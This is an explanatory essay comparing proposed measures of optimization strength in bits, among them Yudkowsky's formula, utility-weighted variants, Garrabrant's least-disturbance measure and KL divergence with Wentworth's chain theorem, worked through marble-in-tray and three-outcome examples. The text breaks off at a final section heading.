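# Measuring optimization strength without a presupposed preference ordering

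## Optimization strength in bits and what it takes as given

Optimization, in the broad sense used here, is any process that pushes the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Examples include an engineer designing a car, natural selection, and a chess program playing towards a win. Optimization strength measures how strongly a process steers outcomes, usually in bits. A process shows 1 bit of strength if it brings about an outcome that had a one in two chance of happening without it, 2 bits if the chance was one in four, and so on.

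A numerical measure of optimization strength is appealing partly because information, once a loosely used word, became measurable. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication let engineers measure information in bits, whatever the message was about. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) ask whether the same could be done for optimization.

The rest of the appeal comes from worries about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in the essay *Optimization* (2008) that whether a machine is "really" intelligent makes no difference to the danger. The more strongly a system steers the future, the more harm or good it can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related theorem. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy for what people want causes catastrophe, unless the proxy takes an astronomical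 number of bits to specify. If the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough, a suitable proxy improves on present performance. These arguments give a reason to measure how strongly a given system optimizes, but the "optimization pressure" in the theorem is a parameter of a mathematical model, and measuring it in a running system is a separate problem.

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, try to score running systems, specifically language models equipped with tools, by how short a code is enough to reconstruct a target object with the system's help. The target might be a chess move or a protein sequence. A stronger system needs a shorter code. Qin and Zhang fix the distribution of tasks, the interface and the computing budget in advance, and they also choose the targets.

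### Yudkowsky's measure

The standard starting point is a recipe from 2008. List the possible outcomes and rank them from worse to better, allowing ties; this ranking is the preference ordering. Look at the outcome that actually came about. Add up the probability, in the absence of any optimizing, of every outcome that ranks as high or higher. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm:

strength of outcome x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

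If a process reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 2/8, which scores 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits. The measure uses a logarithm because the probabilities in real cases can be extremely small. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines randomly reordering the letters of a book until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion tries.

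P in the formula is the default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer were absent or inactive. In the 2008 essays it is often just a count of possible states, all weighted equally. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel include it explicitly, as the distribution one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. They also score actions, giving each action the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

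The number measures how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if they believed no optimizer was present. A high score does not necessarily mean that an optimizer was probably at work, as a reader who commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* explained. Suppose we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

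The number of bits also doesn't measure intelligence, because it ignores the resources a process uses. Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimization strength by those resources. Evolution is stupid by this measure, because human engineers get their results with vastly less time and material. Another reader complained that exhaustive search usually comes out as the best algorithm when resources are ignored. That would be a fair objection if the number were meant to measure intelligence, but it is weak against a measure of steering, since a wasteful process still reaches its outcome.

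Biologists use the same formula under the name "functional information". It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of a system's possible configurations that perform some function at or above a given level. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong et al., 2023) uses this measure and credits it to Szostak and coworkers. A strand of ten RNA letters has 4¹⁰ possible sequences, about a million, so a sequence that outperforms all the others scores 20 bits. An enzyme scores above zero for the reaction it catalyses and at or near zero for most other reactions. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently calculate functional information for most complex systems, because that requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs. Yudkowsky says much the same about his own version, which he treats as an ideal for practical measures to approximate.

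The formula takes a preference ordering and a default distribution as given. The following sections describe attempts to do without the ordering.

### A marble in 16 slots

A toy case shows the dependence on the ordering. A tray has 16 slots, and a marble is equally likely to be in any of them. After a device acts on the tray, the marble is equally likely to be in slot 13, 14, 15 or 16. These new probabilities are the achieved distribution, which is the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer acting.

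If higher slots are better, 4 of the 16 slots are at least as good as slot 13, so a marble there scores 2 bits. A marble in slot 16 scores 4 bits, because the probability of doing that well is 1/16. If lower slots are better, slot 16 is the worst outcome and scores 0 bits. Another observer might care only whether the marble is in one of the last four slots.

| Marble ends in | Higher is better | Lower is better | Slots 13 to 16 tie for best |
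|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 13 | 2.00 bits | 0.30 bits | 2 bits |
| Slot 14 | 2.42 bits | 0.19 bits | 2 bits |
| Slot 15 | 3.00 bits | 0.09 bits | 2 bits |
| Slot 16 | 4.00 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Expected score | 2.85 bits | 0.15 bits | 2 bits |

The device does the same thing to the marble in every column, yet the highest expected score is almost 20 times the lowest. With no device, the expected score is about 1.23 bits under either strict ranking, because a randomly placed marble usually beats some of the slots. The lowest score is below this baseline, so the device makes the expected result worse for someone who prefers low slots.

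Information theory offers three quantities that describe the marble without any mention of better or worse. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

It is 4 bits for the untouched tray, with its 16 equally likely slots, and 2 bits once the device has narrowed the marble down to four. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions, here the achieved distribution q and the default p:

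D(q‖p) = Σ q log₂(q/p)

Each of the last four slots has gone from probability 1/16 to 1/4, a ratio of 4, so the divergence is 2 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. Swapping p and q makes it infinite here, because the default gives positive probability to slots that have zero probability under the achieved distribution.

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells on average about another. In symbols it is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains once Y is known:

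I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

A lamp that shows which half of the untouched tray holds the marble cuts the uncertainty about the marble's position from 4 bits to 3, so the lamp and the position have 1 bit of mutual information.

The drop in entropy and the KL divergence are both 2 bits, which is also the score when the last four slots tie for best. These figures agree largely because the example is simple. If the marble had started out almost certainly in slot 1, the same device would have raised its entropy, while the KL divergence would still have been positive. In the original tray, both measures would still be 2 bits if the device had moved the marble to slots 1 to 4, or to any other four slots with equal chances, so they reflect how much the device narrowed down the marble's position but not which slots it favored.

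### Reasons to drop the ordering

Often nobody knows what the ordering is. In Yudkowsky's example, someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. If some mind wanted exactly that string, 30 bits of optimization took place. If not, there was no optimization, and the string alone does not show whether any mind wanted it. He also describes a visitor who finds alien machinery wired with flexible high-temperature superconductors and could infer powerful optimization without knowing what the electricity was for. That visitor still relies on an ordering from human engineering, which ranks cables by how well they carry current. Machinery that solved no problem a human would recognise would be much harder to score.

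Some processes may have no consistent ordering. Natural selection can favour one variant of a gene, allele A, over allele B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking fits that cycle, and Yudkowsky concludes in *Optimization* that we cannot interpret a system as optimizing while it goes around one. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) later measured something close to this in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*. They competed clones from the start, generation 335 and the end of a 1,000-generation experiment against each other in pairs. The middle clone was 3.8% fitter than the founder, and the late clone was 1.2% fitter than the middle one. The late clone should therefore have beaten the founder by about 5%, but it often lost.

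The cause was a virus inside the yeast cells. The founder's virus makes a toxin that kills yeast without immunity. The lineage had first lost the ability to make the toxin and later its immunity to it. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the founder, the late clone won by 4.3%. Even with the virus present, the late clone could win if it started out common enough. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) compared strains in groups of three and found that the fitness differences in several combinations did not add up, and were typically off by around 20% in either direction. This failure to add up is weaker than a cycle, since A can beat C by less than expected and still beat it.

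How much this counts against orderings is debatable. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a prisoner offered food, water or a good book every few hours can coherently choose different things at different times. Likewise, ranking whole yeast populations, including the proportions of each clone, might work where ranking clones fails. But someone would still have to find the right description of the outcomes before the formula could be used to calculate a number.

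The third problem is that an observer can choose the ordering after seeing the result. Wherever the marble lands, an observer who ranks that slot alone at the top gets a score of 4 bits, the most the tray allows. In the same way, any string of 30 coin flips can score 30 bits. The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that, without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences, any behaviour might count as optimizing some preferences. He added that this seems to cause little difficulty in practice. Measures that infer the goal from behaviour start from Yudkowsky's answer that a supposed goal must improve predictions enough to outweigh its own complexity.

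Some researchers do not regard dependence on a goal as a fault. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource into progress towards its goal. It defends this dependence by analogy with information, which has meaning only relative to a prior, and energy, which has meaning only relative to a frame of reference. Wong and colleagues similarly hold that functional information is not subjective, since one can specify the function and the environment objectively. This seems right. The 2.85 bits and the 0.15 bits for the marble do not contradict each other because they are answers to different questions, and an engineer who knows what a device is for should ask the relevant one. But the defence does not help someone who faces an unfamiliar system and does not know which question to ask.

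### The other two inputs

A measure of optimization strength might do without a preference ordering, the default, or the line between the optimizer and its environment. A proposal that drops the ordering can still depend heavily on the other two.

If the tray is tilted, for instance, the marble might end up in the last four slots half the time even without the device, with each of the four equally likely. With the device, it still ends up there every time, again with equal chances. The KL divergence falls from 2 bits to 1, although the calculation uses no preferences and the marble's final distribution with the device is the same as before. The main dispute about KL divergence as a measure is over what the right default is, and whether there is one.

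The tilt also shows why the boundary of the optimizer matters. The default is what would happen without the optimizer, so it depends on what is removed. If the tilt belongs to the tray, the default is the tilted tray and the device scores 1 bit. If the tilt belongs to the device, because whoever installed the device also propped up one end of the tray, the default is a level tray and the device scores 2 bits again.

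The line between an optimizer and its surroundings is harder to draw for people and machines. One of Yudkowsky's readers said he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could at best build a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. His skills are the same in both places. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he preferred to speak of optimization processes rather than optimizers, because a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, plus a good deal of extra effort at the end. On that view, the bits belong to the whole process, and to get a separate figure for the engineers, one must decide how much of the economy and the science to count as their surroundings.

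## What a measure built on preferences can and cannot satisfy

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so a small improvement can count for as much as a huge one. Several researchers tried to fix this by adding information about how strongly one outcome is preferred to another.

An early post, *How to measure optimisation power*, objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. If an AI's solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only a tiny bit better, we have no reason to fear the AI. A reader replied that this is a property of the problem. Suppose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit gets you into the better half, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. The reply seems right, but it leaves us with two numbers, one for difficulty and one for benefit. MacDermott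 and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a single number. In their view, reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

### Utilities have no fixed scale

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Its usual justification is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it maximized the average of such numbers, its expected utility. The theorem fixes the numbers only up to scale and zero point, so if u describes the agent's choices, a·u + b does too, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. If one temperature gap is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit, though the scales have different zero points and degree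 sizes. A strength score that changes when someone doubles all the utilities or adds 100 to each therefore depends on an arbitrary choice.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel try to avoid this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. Where Yudkowsky asks what share of the default probability lies on outcomes at least as good as x, they ask what share of the default expected utility does:

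score of x = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_worst) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ the same sum over all outcomes ]

Rescaling or shifting the utilities does not change this ratio. Take three outcomes that are equally likely by default, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. The best outcome contributes 4/7 of the total, so it scores 0.81 bits. The middle outcome scores 0 because it and the best outcome together make up the whole total.

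MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the formula because it is too sensitive to the worst outcome. They wrote that adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility can make the score as low as you like. The formula is sensitive to such an outcome, but adding one brings the scores close to Yudkowsky's instead. With an impossible fourth outcome of utility −1,000, the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits and the best scores 1.58, which match Yudkowsky's numbers to two decimals. The three real outcomes differ little in utility compared with their distance from the impossible one, so weighting by utility stops mattering. This is still a serious fault, because an event that cannot happen wipes out the information the formula was designed to use. One reader suggested measuring from the default expected utility instead of the worst outcome, but then the denominator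 is always zero.

The researcher Alex Altair had run into the zero-point problem a decade earlier. Altair (2012), in *mathematical measures of optimization power*, wanted a score that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant positive strength to mean exponential growth in expected utility, because optimizers tend to use their gains to improve themselves. His tentative answer was

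strength = rate of change of expected utility ÷ |expected utility|

The vertical bars take the absolute value so that a negative and falling expected utility doesn't get a positive score. Altair himself thought they looked ad hoc. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the ratio, but moving their zero point does. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 a year, the strength is 0.1. Adding 90 to every utility lowers the strength of the same process to 0.01.

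Altair's defence was that utility may have a natural zero. He proposed setting it at the state where an optimizer has no resources and so cannot do anything. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because a guided missile reaches its best outcome at the moment it destroys itself. One commenter also doubted the requirement of exponential growth, arguing that exponentially growing utility should require growing strength.

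Another suggestion under the post, from Alex Mennen, solves both the scale and the zero-point problem. It takes the expected utility of what the agent does, subtracts the average over everything it could have done, and divides by the standard deviation across those options. This requires a list of options, each weighted equally. Altair objected that natural selection and forest fires have no clear list of outputs. He also pointed out that random output may be the wrong zero, because a car with random outputs jerks around and hits things, while a car with no capability stays still.

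### Utility as a target distribution

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, describes optimization as shortening the world's description in a chosen code, which gives another way to measure it in bits. An efficient code gives probable outcomes short descriptions, as Morse code gives the common letter E a single dot. If m(x) is the probability of outcome x, the ideal description of x has −log₂ m(x) bits. Suppose the code is designed for a world in which a certain plot of land probably has a house on it. Piles of lumber then take many bits to describe and a finished house takes few, so building the house shortens the description.

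Any utility function on a finite set of outcomes supplies such a code through the distribution

m(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y)

With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the powers of two are 1, 8 and 16, so the target distribution m is 4%, 32% and 64%. Describing the three outcomes takes 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits respectively. The average is 2.31 bits by default, and a device that always produces the middle outcome reduces it to 1.64. The saving of 0.67 bits equals the gain in expected utility, from 2.33 to 3. The two are always equal because the average description length is a constant minus the expected utility, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing average description length.

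The average length also splits into two parts, where q is the achieved distribution:

average length = H(q) + D(q‖m)

The KL divergence D(q‖m) measures the mismatch between what happens, q, and the target, m. By default, the entropy is 1.58 bits and the mismatch is 0.73 bits. When the middle outcome is certain, the entropy is 0 but the mismatch is 1.64 bits, since the target gives that outcome a probability of only 32%. If the entropy cannot change, as Wentworth suggests may be the case in thermodynamics, the whole task is to make the world match m. An optimizer that can reduce entropy will instead make the best outcome certain, because the entropy and mismatch then total only 0.64 bits, compared with 1.12 bits for a perfect match with the target.

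MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out a simple flaw in the proposal as a measure of strength. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 leaves the preferences unchanged, but the device then saves 1.33 bits instead of 0.67. The bits are therefore just units of utility. Wentworth had already noted that each utility function has a family of target distributions, one for every positive scale. A reader suggested that real systems might pick better options more often without always picking the best. The scale would then show how large a difference in utility has to be before it has much effect on the system's choices. Another reader asked how to find that scale, and got no answer.

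A different objection to any count of bits is that it ignores how much work an outcome takes. If ten heavy rocks are to be placed in a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes, filling the top row narrows down their positions exactly as much as filling the bottom row, but takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that the energy could have been used to shorten the description of something else, so a full account has to include the rest of the world. That may well be right in principle, but it makes the number much harder to calculate.

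### Six requirements and what satisfies them

In August 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel approached the problem from the other end. They wrote down what a good measure should do and asked which formulas qualify. The measure takes a default distribution p, an achieved distribution q and a utility function u. Write E_q[u] for the expected utility under q. They had six formal requirements:

- **Continuity:** small changes in p, q or u make only small changes in the score.
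- **Invariance under positive scaling:** multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- **Invariance under translation:** adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score alone.
- **Zero for unchanged expected utility:** if E_q[u] = E_p[u], the score is 0.
- **Strict monotonicity:** of two achieved distributions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
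- **Convex-linearity:** if a coin flip decides between two achieved distributions, the score of the mixture is the average of their scores, and likewise for any other odds.

Convex-linearity is the least obvious of these. It holds exactly when each outcome has a score and a distribution's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. Entropy has this structure because it is the average surprise of the outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also informally required the measure to be interesting and not weird.

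Every measure that meets the six has the form

strength = c · (E_q[u] − E_p[u])

where c is positive and can depend on p and u but not on q. The proof is short. By convex-linearity, the score is the average under q of some function f of the outcomes. By strict monotonicity, ranking distributions by the average of f gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that f is a rescaled and shifted version of u, so f = c·u + b. The zero requirement fixes b, because the average of f under the default has to be 0. The two invariance rules make c shrink in proportion when someone scales the utilities up. (Strictly, continuity has to make an exception for the utility function that makes all outcomes equally good. Shrinking the utilities towards it would leave the score unchanged until it suddenly became zero.)

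The six requirements are compatible, but they yield only expected utility in new units, with c left to choose. One choice divides by the gap between the best and worst utilities, but then a terrible, impossible outcome pushes every score towards zero. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested two others: the number of standard deviations by which expected utility beats the default, and the fraction achieved of the largest possible gain. In the three-outcome example, making the middle outcome certain scores 0.39 standard deviations, or 40% of the possible gain. Impossible disasters affect neither figure. Both measures seem usable for someone who knows the utilities, although the first can become arbitrarily large when the default is nearly certain. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel left open whether a cleverer c might be interesting. They also conceded that the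 search might be misguided, since a utility function already measures what is being optimized, whereas a probability is not yet a measure of information.

Yudkowsky's measure has a different form, so it must break at least one requirement, and it in fact breaks three. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's counterexample to strict monotonicity uses the same three outcomes, with default probabilities of 1/3 each and utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One device always produces the middle outcome, and another produces the worst or the best with equal probability.

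| Achieved distribution | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's expected bits | Standard deviations above default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 1/3 each | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Middle outcome, always | 3 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Worst or best, even odds | 2 | 0.79 | −0.20 |

The gamble scores more bits than the sure middle outcome but has lower utility. Worse still, the middle outcome improves on the default of doing nothing but scores fewer bits than it, while the gamble does harm and scores more. Moving from the middle outcome to the best halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good, so it adds a full bit, but it adds only one unit of utility.

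The table also shows that the zero requirement fails, since the default itself scores 0.72 bits. Continuity fails at ties. As the utility of the worst outcome rises gradually from 0 to 3, the score of the middle outcome stays at 0.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.

A reader's example raises doubts about these requirements. Suppose someone wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. By strict monotonicity, the robbery shows less optimization, although it may be much harder to carry out. One can reply that only useful optimization deserves credit. Strict monotonicity does suit a measure of benefit, but the number would then no longer measure difficulty, which is what bits are suited to.

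### Altair's case for the ordering alone

By 2023 Altair had stopped using utilities. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) he describes optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering over time, whether or not any mind prefers the higher states. His examples include a probe rolling to the bottom of a crater and a rocket bringing samples back to Earth. To say the probe has moved up the ordering, we need to know that lower ground ranks higher, but not by how much.

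On his account, utilities become necessary when something has to choose between gambles. Suppose the states A to E run from worst to best and an agent starts in C. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The agent cannot choose sensibly without some idea of how much better E is than D. Natural selection does not choose between gambles, because mutations appear and some of their carriers die. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, doesn't either, because it only takes a step downhill. So optimization needs only an ordering, but agents, a special kind of optimizer, also need utilities.

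An investor who wants as many dollars as possible and one who wants to maximize the logarithm of her dollars rank all certain outcomes the same way. But given a choice between $20 for certain and an even chance of $1 or $100, the first takes the gamble and the second takes the $20. Yudkowsky's formula gives both investors the same scores.

This is an attractive definition of optimization, but it does not by itself measure strength. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, says that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving up. Telling which of two systems optimizes more strongly typically requires a probability measure or even a utility function. Altair's draft likewise uses a prior probability over states to assign bits to each state, and measures the strength of a change as the difference in bits between the later state and the earlier one.

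*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that an ordering of states is not always enough to compare agents when chance is involved. Suppose one agent reaches the best or the third-best state with even odds, and another reaches the second-best or the fourth-best. If the second agent gets its better result more than half the time, it is more likely to reach at least the second-best state, but only the first agent can reach the best. The ordering alone cannot decide between them. Even without chance, someone has to choose when to evaluate the state. With only an ordering, one can take the worst, median or best state over time, but not the average. Altair answered that he never aggregates over time, because only the latest state matters.

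Averaging Yudkowsky's bits settles the comparison between the two agents, but only by reintroducing utilities. In the three-outcome example, a device that maximizes expected bits makes the same choices as an agent with utilities of 0, 0.58 and 1.58. Those numbers come from the default distribution, not from anyone's preferences, and a different default would give different attitudes to risk for the same ordering. The objection therefore seems sound for any setting with real uncertainty. Altair's case is strongest for the systems he applies it to, which follow fixed rules from one state to the next.

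### The least disturbance that would do as well

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity instead. Start with some measure of how much an action disturbs the world, one that takes no account of goals. Then ask how small a disturbance would have been enough to achieve a result at least as good. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, though others would do:

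strength = the smallest D(p‖r) among distributions r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u]

This measure counts only the smallest change from the default that would do as well. The earlier device that always produces the middle outcome, for example, has an expected utility of 3. The distribution closest to the default that does as well has probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which shifts a sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best. The device's score is the divergence of 0.14 bits, however drastically the device changed the odds.

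When expected utility falls, the formula above gives zero, so a second term measures the damage. This term is the smallest disturbance needed to turn the achieved distribution into one as good as the default, counted as negative. The even gamble on the extremes scores −0.02 bits, which at least has the right sign. The combined measure meets every requirement except convex-linearity, so a distribution's score is no longer the average of scores for its individual outcomes. In the analogy with Shannon's theory, this is like having entropy without the information content of individual events.

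The direction of the divergence matters a great deal here because, as in the marble example, D(p‖r) is infinite when r rules out something that could have happened by default. A device that makes the best of the three outcomes certain scores infinity, since no other distribution does as well. A device that always put the marble from the 16-slot tray into the top slot would also score infinity, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives it 4 bits. Making the worst of the three outcomes certain scores only −1.26 bits.

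This version rewards reliability. If a coin lands heads half the time by default, a device that gets heads in all but one of a thousand tosses scores about 4 bits. A device that fails once in a million tosses scores about 9 bits, and one that never fails scores infinity. That could be useful for comparing safety systems, but it is an odd way to measure how hard it is to get heads.

Reversing the divergence removes the infinity. The smallest D(r‖p) that makes the best of three equally likely outcomes certain is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's number. For the coin, the reversed score never exceeds 1 bit. The two measures agree on every outcome if "at least as good" means that the result is certain to rank at least as high as x. The smallest change that guarantees this keeps the default odds among the outcomes that rank high enough and discards the rest, so the divergence is −log₂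 of the total default probability of the outcomes kept. If the comparison uses expected utility instead, the sure middle outcome scores 0.12 bits rather than 0.58, because a small shift in the odds would have been just as good on average.

Garrabrant's measure uses preferences only to decide which other distributions would have done as well. Without that comparison, it measures only the disturbance that actually took place. For the device that always produces the middle outcome, that disturbance, D(q‖p), is 1.58 bits, whether or not the middle outcome is good.

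## KL divergence from what would have happened by default

The disturbance in Garrabrant's measure can also serve as a measure by itself. With p for the default distribution and q for the achieved one, the proposal is

strength = D(q‖p) = Σ q log₂(q/p)

On the level tray, the marble device scores 2 bits under every preference ordering.

*Explanations for KL divergence* (2026) lists several ways to understand the quantity, and hypothesis testing fits best here. Suppose an observer doesn't know whether the device is running. A marble is four times as likely to land in slot 14 with the device as without it, so finding one there quadruples the odds that the device is running, which is 2 bits of evidence. D(q‖p) is the average evidence per trial when the device is running, so it measures how clearly an optimizer's presence shows in the outcomes.

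### Comparison with the fall in entropy

On the tilted tray, each of the last four slots has a default probability of 1/8, and each of the other twelve has 1/24. The device scores only 1 bit of KL divergence from this default, but it lowers the entropy by 1.79 bits, from 3.79 to 2.

| Default | Achieved | KL divergence | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level tray | Slots 13 to 16 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
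| Tilted tray | Slots 13 to 16 | 1.00 bit | 1.79 bits |
| Tilted tray | Slots 1 to 4 | 2.58 bits | 1.79 bits |
| Tilted tray | All 16 slots equally likely | 0.19 bits | −0.21 bits |

To see where the gap comes from, call −log₂ p(x) the default surprise of outcome x. The entropy H(p) is the average default surprise of the outcomes that occur by default. The KL divergence averages the same surprise over the outcomes that occur with the optimizer:

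D(q‖p) = average default surprise of the achieved outcomes − H(q)

fall in entropy = H(p) − H(q)

On the level tray, every slot has a surprise of 4 bits, so the average surprise is 4 bits whichever outcomes we average over, and the KL divergence equals the fall in entropy for any device. On the tilted tray, the last four slots each have a surprise of 3 bits, which is 0.79 bits less than the default average, and the KL divergence is lower than the fall in entropy by the same amount. Only a uniform default guarantees that the two agree for every device, although they can agree by coincidence in other cases.

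KL divergence seems to measure steering better than the fall in entropy does in this example. Moving the marble to slots 1 to 4 reduces entropy by the same amount as moving it to slots 13 to 16, but the first means working against the tilt, while the marble was fairly likely to end up in slots 13 to 16 anyway. KL divergence reflects this difference, at 2.58 bits for slots 1 to 4 and 1 bit for slots 13 to 16.

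### Bits are lost over a distance

Optimizers often act on something close at hand to affect something far away. A programmer presses keys, the keys change a file, and the file changes what a distant machine does. In 2022 Wentworth proved that D(q‖p) cannot grow along such a chain, so its value in bits at the optimizer's direct output is an upper limit on its value anywhere further along.

Let X be one link in the chain and Y the next. The divergence between two joint distributions equals the divergence for one variable plus the average divergence that remains for the other variable once the first is known. We can take the variables in either order:

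D(q(X,Y)‖p(X,Y)) = D(q(X)‖p(X)) + D(q(Y|X)‖p(Y|X))

D(q(X,Y)‖p(X,Y)) = D(q(Y)‖p(Y)) + D(q(X|Y)‖p(X|Y))

The last term of the first line is zero, because Y responds to X in the same way with or without the optimizer. The last term of the second line cannot be negative, because no KL divergence is. Both lines have the same left-hand side, so

D(q(X)‖p(X)) ≥ D(q(Y)‖p(Y))

Repeating the argument link by link covers a chain of any length.

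We can check this with the lamp that shows which half of the level tray holds the marble. By default, the lamp shows either half with equal probability. With the device running, it always shows the upper half, so its divergence is 1 bit, compared with 2 bits for the marble's position. The 1-bit difference is the last term of the second line. Given that the marble is in the upper half, it could be in any of eight slots by default but in only four with the device. If the lamp shows the wrong half a tenth of the time, its divergence drops to 0.53 bits.

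A reader pointed out that the result was already in a standard information theory textbook, as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If the default is uniform at every stage, a shrinking divergence means that the entropy of the optimized world rises towards the maximum.

Another reader suspected that one optimizer could make a later one more effective, so that the total would grow despite the theorem. A version of his example has 128 equally likely states. A later process merges the first 64 states in groups of four and the other 64 in pairs. An early optimizer that restricts the system to the first 64 states applies 1 bit of optimization and leaves the system where the later process compresses more. The entropy reduction due to the early optimizer grows from 1 bit before the merging to 1.5 bits after it, but the KL divergence is 1 bit at both stages. The example is therefore consistent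 with the theorem for KL divergence, but it shows that the same result doesn't hold for entropy reduction in general.

The later process can itself be an optimizer, as long as it follows the same rule whether or not the early one acts. Wentworth assumed that only the optimizer differs between the two cases and the rest of the world works the same way. One critic asked what happens if someone's actions change another agent's inner workings, so that the agent responds differently from then on. We can treat those inner workings as part of X, but X then has to include everything the optimizer affected that later events depend on.

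X must also carry all of the optimizer's influence on Y. The same critic gave an example that amounts to putting the lamp before the marble in the chain, which seems to increase the divergence from 1 bit to 2. Wentworth replied that the direction of the causal arrows shouldn't matter as long as each link mediates between the earlier and later ones. That is right, but the lamp does not mediate between the device and the marble, so an analyst who gets the order wrong can't rely on the theorem.

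Optimizers that observe before acting need more careful treatment. Suppose a device checks a tossed coin and turns it over if it shows tails. In the default, the device's action doesn't depend on what it observes, and it turns the coin over at random half the time. The divergence between the action distributions is 0 bits, since the device turns the coin equally often in both cases. But the divergence between the outcome distributions is 1 bit, because the coin always ends up heads with the device and only half the time in the default. For the theorem to hold, the first link in the chain must be the coin's initial side and the action together, whose joint distribution diverges from the default by 1 bit.

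### The absent player

A commenter on Wentworth's theorem applied it to an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, which lets a player send 36 million bits in an hour. The commenter concluded that if a player can make something crazy happen within that hour, such as every character falling dead at once, it must already have had a probability of at least 1 in 2^(36 million).

This assumes that the game receives random input when the player is absent. In *All of tgbrooks's Comments + Replies*, another commenter, tgbrooks, objected that an absent player sends nothing. The default then gives probability 1 to an hour of zeros and probability 0 to everything else, so a single key press makes the divergence infinite and the limit excludes nothing. With random input the limit is finite, but tgbrooks thought it was trivial, because if every possible input string has some minimum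 chance of occurring by default, any outcome the player's string produces has at least that chance too.

If the default is random input, even a player who walks away from the keyboard scores the full 36 million bits, because an hour of zeros is as improbable as any other string of that length.

In the same exchange kave, another commenter, suggested using the inputs of an "instinctual" player, perhaps from a statistical model of which keys players tend to press after others. This would avoid both extremes, but kave didn't know how to derive such a player in general. The default could instead allow for accidental presses, such as by a cat or an elbow. If a key has a one-in-a-million chance of being pressed at any given moment by default, each deliberate press adds about 20 bits, and 10,000 presses add about 200,000. With a one-in-a-billion chance, they add about 300,000. The score is then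 finite, but it depends heavily on the guessed chance of an accidental press.

A different objection is that small outputs can have enormous effects. Suppose someone sends a few lines of code to a remote server, and the code starts a superintelligence that optimizes the whole world. Two hundred characters, each picked from the 95 on a standard keyboard, amount to about 1,300 bits. By the theorem, the sender's effect on the world cannot exceed that, while typing a novel of half a million characters scores over 3 million bits against the same default.

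Wentworth accepted the point but replied that the sender of those few lines cannot choose what the superintelligence aims at. Choosing a target takes more bits, and without them the sender can only steer the world towards an outcome that was already fairly likely.

The reply is correct but limited. If the code has a slot for the goal, choosing one of a million goals takes only 20 more bits. The server produces most of the effect, but because it is also present in the default, none of its power counts towards the sender's score. That may be the right way to assign credit, but it means that a low score measured at the keyboard is no evidence that the consequences will be small.

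### What the bits count

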